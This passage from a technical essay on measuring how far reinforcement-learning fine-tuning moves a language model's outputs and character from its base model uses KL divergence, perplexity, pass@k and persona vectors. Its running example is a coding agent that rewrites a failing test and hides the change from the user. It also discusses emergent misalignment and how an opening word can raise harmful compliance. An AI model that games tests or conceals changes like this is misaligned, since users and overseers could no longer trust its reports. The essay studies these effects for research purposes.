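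A quadratic curve in KL(base ‖ policy), measured on the digits, explained almost all the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), where "base" means the network before the further training. KL(policy ‖ base) did nearly as well, at 0.93. Measures of change in the network's weights scored between 0.34 and 0.58, and measures of change in its activations scored 0.52 and 0.55. In the language models, a quadratic curve in KL(base ‖ policy) had an R² of 0.71.

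Another experiment with the toy network supports the idea that distance matters more than the training method. Shenfeld and colleagues found the fully correct answers closest to the network's existing outputs and used them for supervised training. This network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. They conclude that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting because the model learns from its own outputs, which keeps it near where it started. In a comparison of four training methods on the chemistry task, the two that sampled from the current model kept it closer to its starting point than the two that used fixed examples.

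They also prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(policy ‖ base). A step in the proof is useful for measuring persona change. If the base model solves a problem with probability μ, then for any policy that always solves it

KL(policy ‖ base) = ln(1/μ) + KL(policy ‖ the base model's correct solutions)

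The first term is the unavoidable divergence from filtering out wrong answers. The second measures how far the policy's correct solutions differ from the ones the base model would have written, and in the ideal case it is zero. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 20 attempts, and a policy that always solves it is 11 nats away. Filtering accounts for 3 nats, so the other 8 need another explanation, such as a new style, a new persona or a new way of reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that real networks don't meet the conditions of the proof, so researchers have to measure the second term. This is hardest on problems the base model almost never solves, because μ is hard to estimate there.

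The link between KL and forgetting is weaker in other settings. Chen and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models to follow formatting instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. Across models, methods and tasks, the Pearson correlation between KL(base ‖ policy) and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain roughly a quarter of the variation. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.71, which comes from a curve fitted to models that all had the same starting point. Chen and colleagues also estimated each divergence from only 100 examples.

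Individual results still show that KL does not reliably measure damage. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was trained on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions, its divergence was 39 and its average score on other tasks fell by 34.6 percentage points. When it was trained on a larger model's answers to Countdown problems, its divergence was 1,255, about 32 times as large, but its average score fell by only 24.2 points. The difference between the tasks is probably part of the reason, since changing the format of a long answer can add many nats without harming other skills.

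The two studies agree about reinforcement learning itself. For the two models whose divergences Chen and colleagues list, reinforcement learning moved them 7 to 25 times less on every task than whichever of the two supervised methods moved them less. Across all four models, reinforcement learning lowered average scores on other tasks by at most 3.4 points. Those tasks included two safety tests, which are closer to character than arithmetic is. In open-ended chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 before training and 41% to 43% after reinforcement learning on any of the three tasks. Supervised training on Countdown reduced the figure to zero.

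However, a model can keep its old abilities and still acquire a character it never had, as a simulation by Chen and colleagues shows. They represent a model as a mixture of two bell curves, one for prior knowledge and one for the new task, and train it towards a target where the second curve is in a different place. An update that behaves like reinforcement learning moves the second curve to its target and leaves the first almost untouched, so the simulated model forgets very little. If the two curves were personas, the model would clearly have left the persona set, because one curve has moved to where neither was before. With the simulation's numbers, a policy that reached the target exactly would be about 2.4 nats per sample from the starting mixture, and reweighting the two original curves would not bring the mixture closer to the target.

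Low forgetting is therefore poor evidence for the persona constraint. Both studies also measure divergence from instruction-tuned models, so they leave out how far those models had already moved from their base models.

### Where in a response the change falls

If reinforcement learning selects one of the base model's personas, divergence should be concentrated where that persona first becomes recognisable. The scattered later peaks in *Sparse but Critical* fit this prediction less well than the peak at the opening does. Both studies that measured divergence by position also swapped text between the base model and the trained model, which tests how much the later differences matter.

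Wang and colleagues had one version of Olmo-3-7B write the opening of a solution and another version finish it. The opening ended two tokens after the first blank line. The results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, were as follows.

| Opening written by | Rest written by | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | Trained model | 43.7% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1% |
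| Trained model | Base model | 77.7% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the opening. The trained model did hardly better than the base model when it had to continue the base model's opening, and the base model did as well as the trained model when it continued the trained model's opening.

The opening also seems to select something like a character. When the base model's response began with "Okay", 97% of solutions contained phrases about checking the work, compared with 5% when it began with "To". The position of "Okay" also mattered. In a test where the base model solved 38% of the problems without help, inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph raised this to about 70%, but inserting it at the third to sixth paragraph lowered it to between 23% and 30%. This is the result to expect if the base model is a mixture of writers, because by the third paragraph the text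 already contains too much evidence of who is writing for one word to outweigh.

Reinforcement learning added very little to Qwen3-14B's math accuracy once the base model was given a good opening. The base model solved 86.6% of MATH-500 when the researchers started its answers with "Alright,", and the trained model solved about 87% without being given an opening. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, the base model with this opening slightly outscored the trained model, 30.0% to 26.6%. Training raised the probability of the opening from 0.04 to 0.58, which requires a divergence of at least 1.2 nats, well below the ceiling for any uncommon persona.

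The swap test measures accuracy, though, and equally accurate models can write quite differently. After the trained model's opening, the trained model wrote 9,408 tokens on average and the base model wrote 6,831. After the base model's opening, the trained model wrote 8,380 and the base model wrote 4,625. Reinforcement learning therefore changed how the model continues a solution as well as how it begins one, although the change in how it continues did not make its answers more accurate.

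The result doesn't always hold either. With the template used in training, Olmo-3-32B solved 89.7% of MATH-500 after training, while its base model solved 85.2% with the opening the researchers selected for that template. But with the template that asks for a boxed answer, the base model reached 91.5% with its selected opening. None of the openings they tried helped Llama-3.1-8B. Their own training runs were a mild form of reinforcement learning, with only 300 updates on maths problems to a small set of added weights.

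*Sparse but Critical* compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions given stronger reinforcement learning, using recipes called SimpleRL and DAPO. DAPO has no KL penalty and lets each update raise a token's probability further. The study measures Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model's distribution with the average of the two. It is the same in both directions, and because it can't exceed ln 2, a few extreme tokens can't dominate the result. On problems from AIME 2024, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. SFT changed a much larger share of positions.

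The researchers then let the base model write solutions but replaced its token with one from the trained model wherever the two models disagreed strongly. With SimpleRL, replacing about 38 tokens per response (4%) raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, the level of the trained model. With DAPO, replacing about 280 tokens (8%) raised accuracy from 8% to 44%. Accuracy rose smoothly with the number of replacements.

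This gradual rise does not fit the idea that the trained model only switched to a different character at the opening. If it had, a few early tokens should have been enough to identify the character, and the base model should then have continued in it without further corrections. In the DAPO version, the base model kept needing corrections.

A rough calculation supports this. Jensen–Shannon divergence is never more than half of KL(policy ‖ base), so each position where it exceeds 0.1, which *Sparse but Critical* treats as high, contributes at least 0.2 nats. About 35 such positions would exceed 6.9 nats. If all 280 replacements for DAPO were at such positions, they would total at least 56 nats, far above the ceiling for any plausible persona, while the 38 for SimpleRL would total about 7.6. These figures are only a rough guide, because both models helped write the text in which the replacements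 were made, and the study removed unlikely tokens before comparing distributions.

But the changes look more like sharpening than a new character, because the trained model mostly chose tokens that were already likely under the base model. At the positions where DAPO changed the model most, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. Only about 5% of these tokens had a probability below 0.01 in the base model. Many were ordinary words such as "the". Sharpening repeated over many tokens can exceed the ceiling without adding any behaviour that a persona would not show. The tokens that were unlikely under the base model deserve more attention than their number suggests, since a new strategy would probably appear there first.

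The models in the two studies may have received different amounts of training. Mild reinforcement learning could change mainly the opening of a response, while longer or less constrained training could change the rest as well. *Sparse but Critical* provides some support for this. It tracked checkpoints of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, during DAPO training and found that the divergence rose throughout the run, fastest at the few positions where it was already highest. Measuring the total KL per response at each checkpoint would show when, if ever, a model passes the ceiling for its likely personas.

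Small changes to the opening of a reply can still have serious effects. Wang and colleagues gave the Olmo-3-7B base model harmful requests and varied how its replies began. When a reply began with a paragraph break and "Okay", 0.2% of responses were harmful, compared with 42.4% when it began with "Okay" and a comma, with no paragraph break. Training can therefore move a model from a cautious character to a compliant one while the model stays within the persona constraint and close to its base in nats.

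### KL penalties and changes of persona

A more direct test is to keep a model close to its starting point during training and see whether its character stays the same. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned instruction-tuned models with six methods, one of which added a KL penalty to ordinary supervised training. In the main experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to solve GSM8K problems, then used a standard questionnaire to measure how often it endorsed narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic statements.

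After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of training, plain SFT had clearly increased these traits, although the training data contained only correct maths. The version with a KL penalty showed no statistically significant change at any point. This suggests that limiting divergence can limit persona drift. Because the comparison is between training methods, it does not show how many nats of divergence correspond to a given amount of drift.

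ORPO also prevented the drift, without using a reference model. This method combines imitation of good answers with a term that favours them over bad ones. Even with the KL penalty, a model can keep the same answers on a personality questionnaire and still become easier to manipulate. Averaged over training lengths, attempts to trick the GSM8K models into harmful answers succeeded 11.5% of the time with the penalty and 8.5% with plain SFT.

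In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) tested whether a KL penalty prevents the effect Betley and colleagues discovered, in which training on insecure code makes a model malicious in general. They fine-tuned models on insecure code and on similarly flawed data about law, medicine and security. Keeping each model close to its original, well-behaved version on the training data was enough to prevent broad misalignment on unrelated questions. This fits the persona picture, in which the same character produces a model's behaviour on a narrow task and elsewhere.

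But the penalty also stopped the models from learning the narrow behaviour and interfered with a harmless arithmetic task that differed from what the models had done before. The penalty restricts every change in output, whether in character or skill. Kaczér and colleagues also cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues in which a little more training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread.

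Both studies of persona change used supervised training, so they are indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. They show that a model kept close to its starting point tends to keep its character, but they don't show that a model that moves far has changed character, which the arithmetic result gives some reason to doubt.

This gap matters more now because several open recipes for reinforcement learning no longer include a KL penalty. DAPO removes it, and both Wang and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues trained without it. Developers of the strongest commercial models rarely publish their full training objectives, so it is unclear how many still use the penalty. Removing it does not necessarily move a model far from its base. Chen and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with and without the penalty and found a similar balance of learning and forgetting in almost every case. The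 exception was Llama models trained to follow formatting instructions. All of these runs made only two passes through the data, so they are weak evidence about the much longer training that frontier models receive.

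## How probable the base model finds the trained model's behaviour

Estimating KL divergence takes the probabilities of two models. A cheaper measure needs only the base model and some text the trained model wrote, and records how probable the base model finds that text. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt x and the tokens before it. Perplexity turns this sum into an average per token:

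perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

where T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 1 means that the base model was certain of every token. A perplexity of 4 means that it was as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

The logarithm of perplexity, averaged over the policy's text, is the cross-entropy between the policy and the base model. It is related to KL divergence by

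KL(policy ‖ base) = cross-entropy − entropy of the policy

The entropy is the same average computed with the policy's own probabilities. It is high if the policy's text varies a lot and zero if the policy always writes the same thing. Perplexity under the base model omits this term, which matters because reinforcement learning often makes a policy's text less varied.

The coding agent with the failing test shows the effect. These figures are for a single action:

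| Policy | Repair, ask, rewrite | Perplexity under itself | Perplexity under the base model | Nats from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The base model | 0.73, 0.22, 0.05 | 2.04 | 2.04 | 0 |
| Always repairs | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.37 | 0.31 |
| Never asks | 0.85, 0, 0.15 | 1.53 | 2.05 | 0.29 |
| Identical to persona 2 | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 1.68 | 4.34 | 0.95 |

The outputs of the policy that never asks have almost the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own outputs, even though the policy rewrites tests three times as often. Its extra repairs are more probable than average and its extra cheating is less probable, so their effects on perplexity nearly cancel out.

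Unusually low perplexity can also be a sign that a policy has changed. Twenty repairs in a row is the most likely sequence of twenty actions, but the base model would produce it only about 1% of the time, because even the independent persona 1 usually does something else at least once. A policy that produces it every time has therefore changed from the base model.

### Perplexity and repeated sampling

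Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used perplexity to test whether RLVR had given models new ways to reason. For each of two problems from the AIME 2024 competition, they generated 16 answers with the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 16 with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers. They concluded that the base model was already likely to write such answers.

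Two problems are very little evidence, and sharpening also produces low perplexity. An average over tokens can also hide important exceptions. Suppose a 1,000-token answer contains five tokens to which the base model gives a probability of one in 10,000. If the policy reliably writes those five tokens, they add 46 nats to the KL divergence, far above the ceiling for any plausible persona, but raise the perplexity by only about 5%.

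Most of the evidence from Yue and colleagues uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem is correct. If the model solves the problem with probability μ on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ

If a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, its pass@1 is 0.1% and its pass@1,024 is 64%. With many samples, pass@k can therefore detect correct answers that the base model rarely produces. It counts a correct answer however the model reaches it, whereas perplexity measures only the probability of the particular text being scored.

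Across maths, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better than the base models with few attempts, but the base models caught up or overtook them with many. In one run on competition maths, 450 steps of training raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 on new problems from 10.2% to 28.3% but lowered its pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In a sample of about fifty programming problems, the starting model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

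Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to GSM8K problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one correct answer with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. The researchers also showed that the method can detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained to imitate a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, solved more problems than its base at every number of attempts.

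These results concern skill, and the persona selection model allows training to teach new skills. Finding no new skills makes it less likely that training built much new machinery, but doesn't show that the model's aims stayed the same. To test character, a researcher could count instances of a particular behaviour instead of correct answers. For example, they could count in how many of 1,000 attempts the base model rewrites a test and hides the change from the user.

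### Empirical support

The support of a distribution is the set of outputs with probability above zero. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that RLVR can't move a model outside its base model's support, because training can only reinforce an answer that the model has sampled. Taken literally, this excludes nothing, since a language model gives every possible text some probability. They therefore define empirical support as the set of correct outputs with probability above a cutoff ε, for example one in 10,000. Training expands the empirical support if it raises a correct output's probability from below ε to above it, and shrinks it if it does the reverse.

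Once the cutoff is stated, observations can contradict the claim that training stays within the base model's support. But the definition applies to individual texts, and any long text is extremely improbable. A 5,000-token answer with a perplexity of 1.3 has a probability of about one in 10⁵⁷⁰. The experiments avoid this difficulty by counting a problem as supported if any sampled answer to it is correct.

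Wu and colleagues drew up to 8,192 answers per maths problem and 2,048 per problem in other subjects from models with up to 7 billion parameters. They drew half as many from larger models and only 256 per problem from the small OLMo-2 model. The table gives the number of problems in each category.

| Trained model | Kept | Lost | Gained | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B | 2,400 | 163 | 36 | 805 |
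| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 | 607 |
| AceReason 7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 | 605 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 23 | 16 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 761 | 104 | 83 | 599 |

Every model lost more solvable problems than it gained during training. ProRL's model could still solve 94% of the problems its starting model could solve. OLMo-2's large gains and losses may be partly due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 300 attempts will often fail to solve it in 256.

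Even 8,192 attempts aren't enough to test a cutoff of one in 10,000. If all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3.7 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failures in a row.

Wu and colleagues also use the policy's KL divergence from the base model to derive an upper limit on the probability that training can give to outputs outside the empirical support. The limit includes the square root of twice that divergence, so at half a nat it reaches 1 and no longer excludes anything. Changing how a model usually opens its answers can take more than half a nat, as the earlier results on "Okay" and "Alright" showed, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

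The starting models in the table had already been post-trained, most of them to imitate worked reasoning, so the counts measure only what reinforcement learning added to those models.

### Long training and new behaviour

ProRL, a training recipe by Liu and colleagues (2025), is the best-known reply to Yue and colleagues. It trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual. It includes a KL penalty but periodically resets the reference model, so the policy can keep moving away from its starting point. Liu and colleagues argued that earlier studies relied too heavily on maths, on which base models had already been trained heavily. On logic puzzles that the starting model handled badly, they found improvements that persisted at large k.

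Wu and colleagues tested the same model on such puzzles and found that the starting model already had some of the apparently new abilities but rarely showed them. In one puzzle, the model has to colour a network of 20 points so that no two connected points match. ProRL's model solved 88% of these on the first attempt. Its starting model solved almost none on the first attempt, but it solved 41% within 1,024 attempts and 90% within 4,096. Results on a task called Boxnet support Liu and colleagues better. After 16,384 attempts per problem, the starting model had solved 34.5% and ProRL's model 49.2%. This may be because the starting model could do each step but rarely got every step right in the same answer.

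Perplexity suggests a larger change. On the three olympiad problems that only ProRL's model solved, that model's reasoning had a perplexity of 1.52 under the starting model and 1.32 under ProRL's model. Wu and colleagues call this gap modest, but it amounts to 0.14 nats per token. The total gap passes 6.9 nats after about 50 tokens and exceeds 900 nats over an average-length response on that benchmark. Sharpening doesn't explain the gap well, because the starting model's perplexity on its own successful reasoning was only 1.30. Three problems are too few for a firm conclusion, and much of the gap could come from harmless habits of phrasing. Still, a model can solve nearly the same problems as before while writing text that is much less probable under its starting model.

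Later studies have mostly found that reinforcement learning makes existing abilities more reliable. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they were trained from. Yang counted a problem as beyond the starting model if that model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. Such problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to any score, after subtracting the reverse cases. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just 3.5% held up when Yang drew more samples or read the answers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a small maths model. Training had fixed 29 GSM8K problems, and the base model solved all of them when given 64 attempts at each.

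But simple sharpening alone may not produce the gains. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then tried to get the same improvement from the base model by sampling whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, which strongly favours probable text. This helped on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on AIME, and the share of answers ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. The sampling method is approximate, which may explain part of the failure.

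A second experiment avoids that problem. The researchers let the base model write each answer but inserted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose to 18.4%. When they inserted the base model's top choice instead, under the same rule and with the same opening word, accuracy rose only to 14.7%. Training had therefore changed which token the model preferred at these points, and the change improved its answers.

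In one controlled case, reinforcement learning also took a model well beyond what its base model could practically do. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) uses artificial problems with a limit of 256 tokens per answer, and on the hardest ones the usual method takes up too many of those tokens. The pretrained model solved none of these in 1,024 attempts, while the model trained by reinforcement learning solved them reliably within 16. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, find that a model's written reasoning also departs furthest from ordinary language on novel tasks like these.

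These results are compatible if the outcome depends on how often training produces a success. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) supports this with experiments in a simulated world, where an agent had to learn to switch to a new action after its own failures. Training works on groups of attempts at the same problem, and the best predictor of the outcome was the number of groups expected to contain a success with the new action. Below a threshold number of such groups, training only sharpened old behaviour, while above it the agent learned the new action and applied it across different rules.

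For example, suppose a strategy succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and each group contains 16 attempts. On average, a run with 500 groups would include about 0.8 groups with a success, and a run with 50,000 groups would include about 80. Training is therefore much more likely to find the strategy in the longer run, so no fixed ε separates what training can reach from what it can't. Most of the studies above used small models and fairly short training, so they are a poor guide to the longest runs at leading companies.

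### Likelihood under the best persona

The base model's default probabilities already weight the personas, so a rare persona's text looks improbable even when the base model can imitate it perfectly. A better measure for testing the persona constraint scores the trained model's text many times, each time after a description of a different character, and takes the highest score:

best score(y) = maximum over d of ln p(y | x, d)

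where d is a description. With many responses, the researcher can instead fit a single set of weights v to all of them, choosing the weights that maximise

Σ ln( Σ v(d) × p(y | x, d) )

where the outer sum runs over responses and the inner one over descriptions. The policy's entropy doesn't depend on the weights, so the weights that make the text most probable also bring the mixture closest to the policy in KL divergence. This is the distance from the persona set, estimated from samples.

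In the failing-test example, the deferential policy has a perplexity of 4.34 under the base model's default weights. Adding a description of a deferential engineer lowers this to 1.68, which equals the policy's perplexity under itself, so the distance is zero. The policy that never asks has a default perplexity of 2.05, and the best mixture of the two personas lowers it only to 1.89, compared with 1.53 under the policy itself. The remaining gap of 0.22 nats per action is a departure from the base model's personas that the default perplexity did not show.

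A base model does not reliably follow instructions, so the description should be part of a document in which the character would naturally appear, such as a short profile followed by a transcript. The researcher scores only the policy's tokens. The researcher then fits the mixture weights on one set of responses and measures the distance on another, because otherwise the mixture could fit chance features of the sample. Subtracting the entropy requires the policy's own probabilities, which companies may not provide for commercial models. Without them, the researcher can still rank descriptions by how well they fit the text, but can't calculate a distance.

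Wang and colleagues showed that an opening of just two tokens can get a base model to perform like the trained model, but matching the trained model's accuracy is easier than matching everything it writes.

### Why the description must be limited

A long enough prompt can make any behaviour probable. The simplest way is to include the policy's exact answer in the prompt with a request to copy it, which brings the perplexity close to 1 whatever the answer says. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each prompt token can carry up to 11.5 nats, so a 200-token description could in principle account for 2,300 nats of divergence. A good score would then reflect the information in the prompt rather than the characters the base model learned.

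Testing on new tasks prevents copying, because a prompt that contains the answer to one problem doesn't help with the next, but a prompt can still state a general rule for how to behave. The description "an engineer who rewrites failing tests about one time in four" is short and works on every task, so it would bring the policy that rewrites tests a quarter of the time close to the persona set. Descriptions therefore need a limit on content as well as length. They could give a character's occupation, history, temperament and aims, but not the conduct under investigation.

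The researcher can also limit the advantage of choosing the best description afterwards by writing the full list before seeing any of the policy's behaviour. An equal mixture of 1,000 descriptions gives any text at least a thousandth of the probability that the best description gives it, so choosing the best one can improve the score by at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however long the descriptions are. The ceiling on selection uses the same inequality. The limit doesn't apply if the researcher keeps revising the prompt until the text becomes probable.

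These limits could exclude a real persona whose character takes a whole novel to convey. As a compromise, the researcher can use existing documents, such as memoirs or interviews, since nobody wrote them to fit the policy, and report the score at several lengths. If a trained model's conduct becomes probable after 50 words about an ordinary sort of person, that is much stronger evidence for selection than if it takes 5,000 words of detailed rules.

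### Length, format and memorised text

Differences in length can look like differences in ability. Yang looked at problems on which a trained model beat its starting model when both had 4,000 tokens per answer. The trained model's accuracy on these was 68% and the starting model's was 44%, but the starting model reached 80% when given 64,000 tokens. It could often solve the problems but ran out of tokens at the lower limit. Length also affects likelihood. A longer text nearly always has a lower total probability, but its perplexity may also be lower if the extra text is repetitive. A fair comparison uses the same token limit for both models and reports both the total log probability and the average per token.

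Format can have a large effect on pass@k. Wu and colleagues found that the automatic checker rejected many correct answers from ProRL's starting model. For example, when asked for the prime factors of 561, the model might write "561 = 3 × 11 × 17", but the checker accepted only "3 × 11 × 17". They clarified the instructions and corrected the format of such answers before scoring them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* attributes most of the gain in short training runs to formatting.

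Perplexity has the same weakness. On AIME 2024 problems, ProRL's starting model had a perplexity of 1.82 on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, the model it had learned to imitate, and 8.76 on reasoning by Claude Sonnet 4. Much of that difference is probably style, since both sets of reasoning addressed the same kind of problem. Researchers who leave the fixed syntax of tool calls out of the score should still include which tool the model chooses and what it does with it, since those may reflect the model's aims.

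Memorised text has the opposite effect on the score. A base model that has seen a software licence thousands of times will give it a perplexity close to 1, so a policy that learns to paste licences into its programs will appear closer to its base without any change in character. Benchmark solutions that were in the training text will also look like the base model's natural output. Yang partly addresses this by including recent contest problems, some published after all the models were released. Researchers measuring conduct can take the same precaution by inventing new situations, because a base model may have memorised responses to well-known ethical dilemmas.

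## Persona directions in the model's activations

Persona vectors depend on the network's intermediate computations, while KL divergence and likelihood depend only on the probabilities the model gives to text. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers it keeps a list of numbers for that token, often several thousand long, and each layer takes this list as input and adds to its values. These numbers are the model's activations. A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, so any change in the activations has a length and a direction.

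Many character traits correspond to directions in the model's activation space, called persona vectors. For example, when a model writes flattery, its activations lie further along one of these directions than when it writes a frank reply.

### Extracting a persona vector

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced the standard way to find these directions in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Here is how it works for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right.

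1. The researcher writes pairs of opposing instructions. One tells the model to please the user, and the other tells it to put accuracy first.
2. The model answers the same questions under both instructions.
3. A second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researcher discards answers that did not follow their instruction. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which applies the method to altruism, keeps a pair only if the altruistic answer scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50.
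4. The researcher averages the activations at one layer over the answers that show the trait, does the same for the answers that lack it, and subtracts the second average from the first. The difference is the persona vector.
5. The researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model answers new questions, which is known as steering, and checks that the trait becomes stronger. When a Stanford student did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for a course project, the judge's sycophancy score rose from 4 to 90 and the answers stayed coherent.

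The steering check matters because the two sets of answers may also differ in irrelevant ways, such as length, and the vector could represent one of those differences instead.

The vector can then measure the trait in any other response. The projection of an activation h onto a persona vector v is

projection = (h · v) / ‖v‖

where h · v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Suppose that activations had only two dimensions and the persona vector was (3, 4), with length 5. An average activation of (2, 1) has a projection of 2. If training moves the average to (5, 5), the projection rises to 7. If training moves it to (6, −2) instead, the projection is still 2, although the activations have moved just as far.

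### Tracking traits during fine-tuning

Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that projections tracked changes of character well under supervised fine-tuning. When they trained a model on data that made it more sycophantic, its projection onto the sycophancy vector rose. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on persona vectors, reports that the vectors could be used to both predict and control personality changes from narrow fine-tuning. Instructions and examples in the prompt also shift activations along these directions. Marks and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning works like conditioning on a character, since training and prompting act through the same internal representation.

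*Where is the Mind?* also gives a simple case where the tracking has to work. Fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector to the activations on every input. If that vector is a multiple of a persona vector, the fine-tuned model is the same as the original model steered with that persona vector. Training can also change how activations depend on the input, and a single average projection would then miss part of the change.

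*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes how to monitor several traits at once. The method extracts seven directions from the model before fine-tuning, keeps them fixed, and records how far the average activation has moved along each one at each checkpoint. A test of the persona constraint needs to do the same with directions from the base model, so that it describes the later model in terms of characters the base model already had.

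### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as lawyer, debugger, ghost and hive, and collected 1,200 answers for each role. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among roles.

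The most important direction was almost the same in all three models. Characters such as bards and ghosts lie at one end, and reviewers and consultants lie at the other. The default Assistant is within 3% of the full range from the reviewer end. On the other leading directions, it is much nearer the middle.

Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over the other roles. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to adopt another identity. For example, Qwen, told to act as an economist, gave its birthplace as São Paulo. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to comply with harmful requests that came with instructions to play a harmful character.

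Two experiments suggest that base models already contain this axis. In one, the base version of Gemma 2 27B processed the answers that the instruction-tuned version had generated for each role, and the main directions in the two models' activations were nearly identical. This is fairly weak evidence, because both models processed the same text, and any capable language model would represent a pirate's answers differently from an accountant's.

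The other experiment is more convincing because it changed what the base models wrote. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the models described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant comes mainly from helpful human characters in the base model, and that post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI. The result supports the persona selection model's account of where the Assistant starts, but it does not show how far long reinforcement learning might move the Assistant from there.

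A model's position on the axis also depends heavily on the conversation. The models stayed close to the Assistant in coding and writing tasks but drifted away when a user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position. A comparison between a base model and a policy therefore has to use the same conversations for both. The axis is only one direction, so a model's position on it isn't enough to identify a character. For example, the angel and demon roles lie at similar distances from the Assistant, although the demon gave more harmful answers.

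### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* followed four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) through the training of OLMo-3-7B. To adapt the extraction method to base models, the researchers described a character called Alex in the third person and had the model continue an account of what he would do, for example after finding a neighbour's wallet. They repeated this at 17 pretraining checkpoints.

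Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, because the method only works once a model can write coherent text. The vector for evil reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

The directions kept changing during pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This is far above chance, since two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular.

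Vectors from pretraining still steered the model after each later stage of training: SFT, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally RLVR. SFT weakened only the effect of the impoliteness vector. DPO weakened the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors, and RLVR reduced them only slightly further. The researchers found a similar overall pattern in Apertus-8B, a model with different training data.

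This is good evidence that inherited persona directions still have an effect after a normal run of RLVR. It is weaker evidence for the persona constraint, because the experiment tests whether old directions still work, not whether training has added new ones. A model with a goal unlike any character's could still become rude when steered towards rudeness. In OLMo-3, RLVR also came last, after SFT and DPO had shaped the Assistant, so the result provides little evidence about reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model.

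### Whether KL divergence registers a change of persona

KL divergence could miss a change of character that hardly affects next-token predictions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this possibility while studying why narrow training on bad advice makes a model malicious in general.

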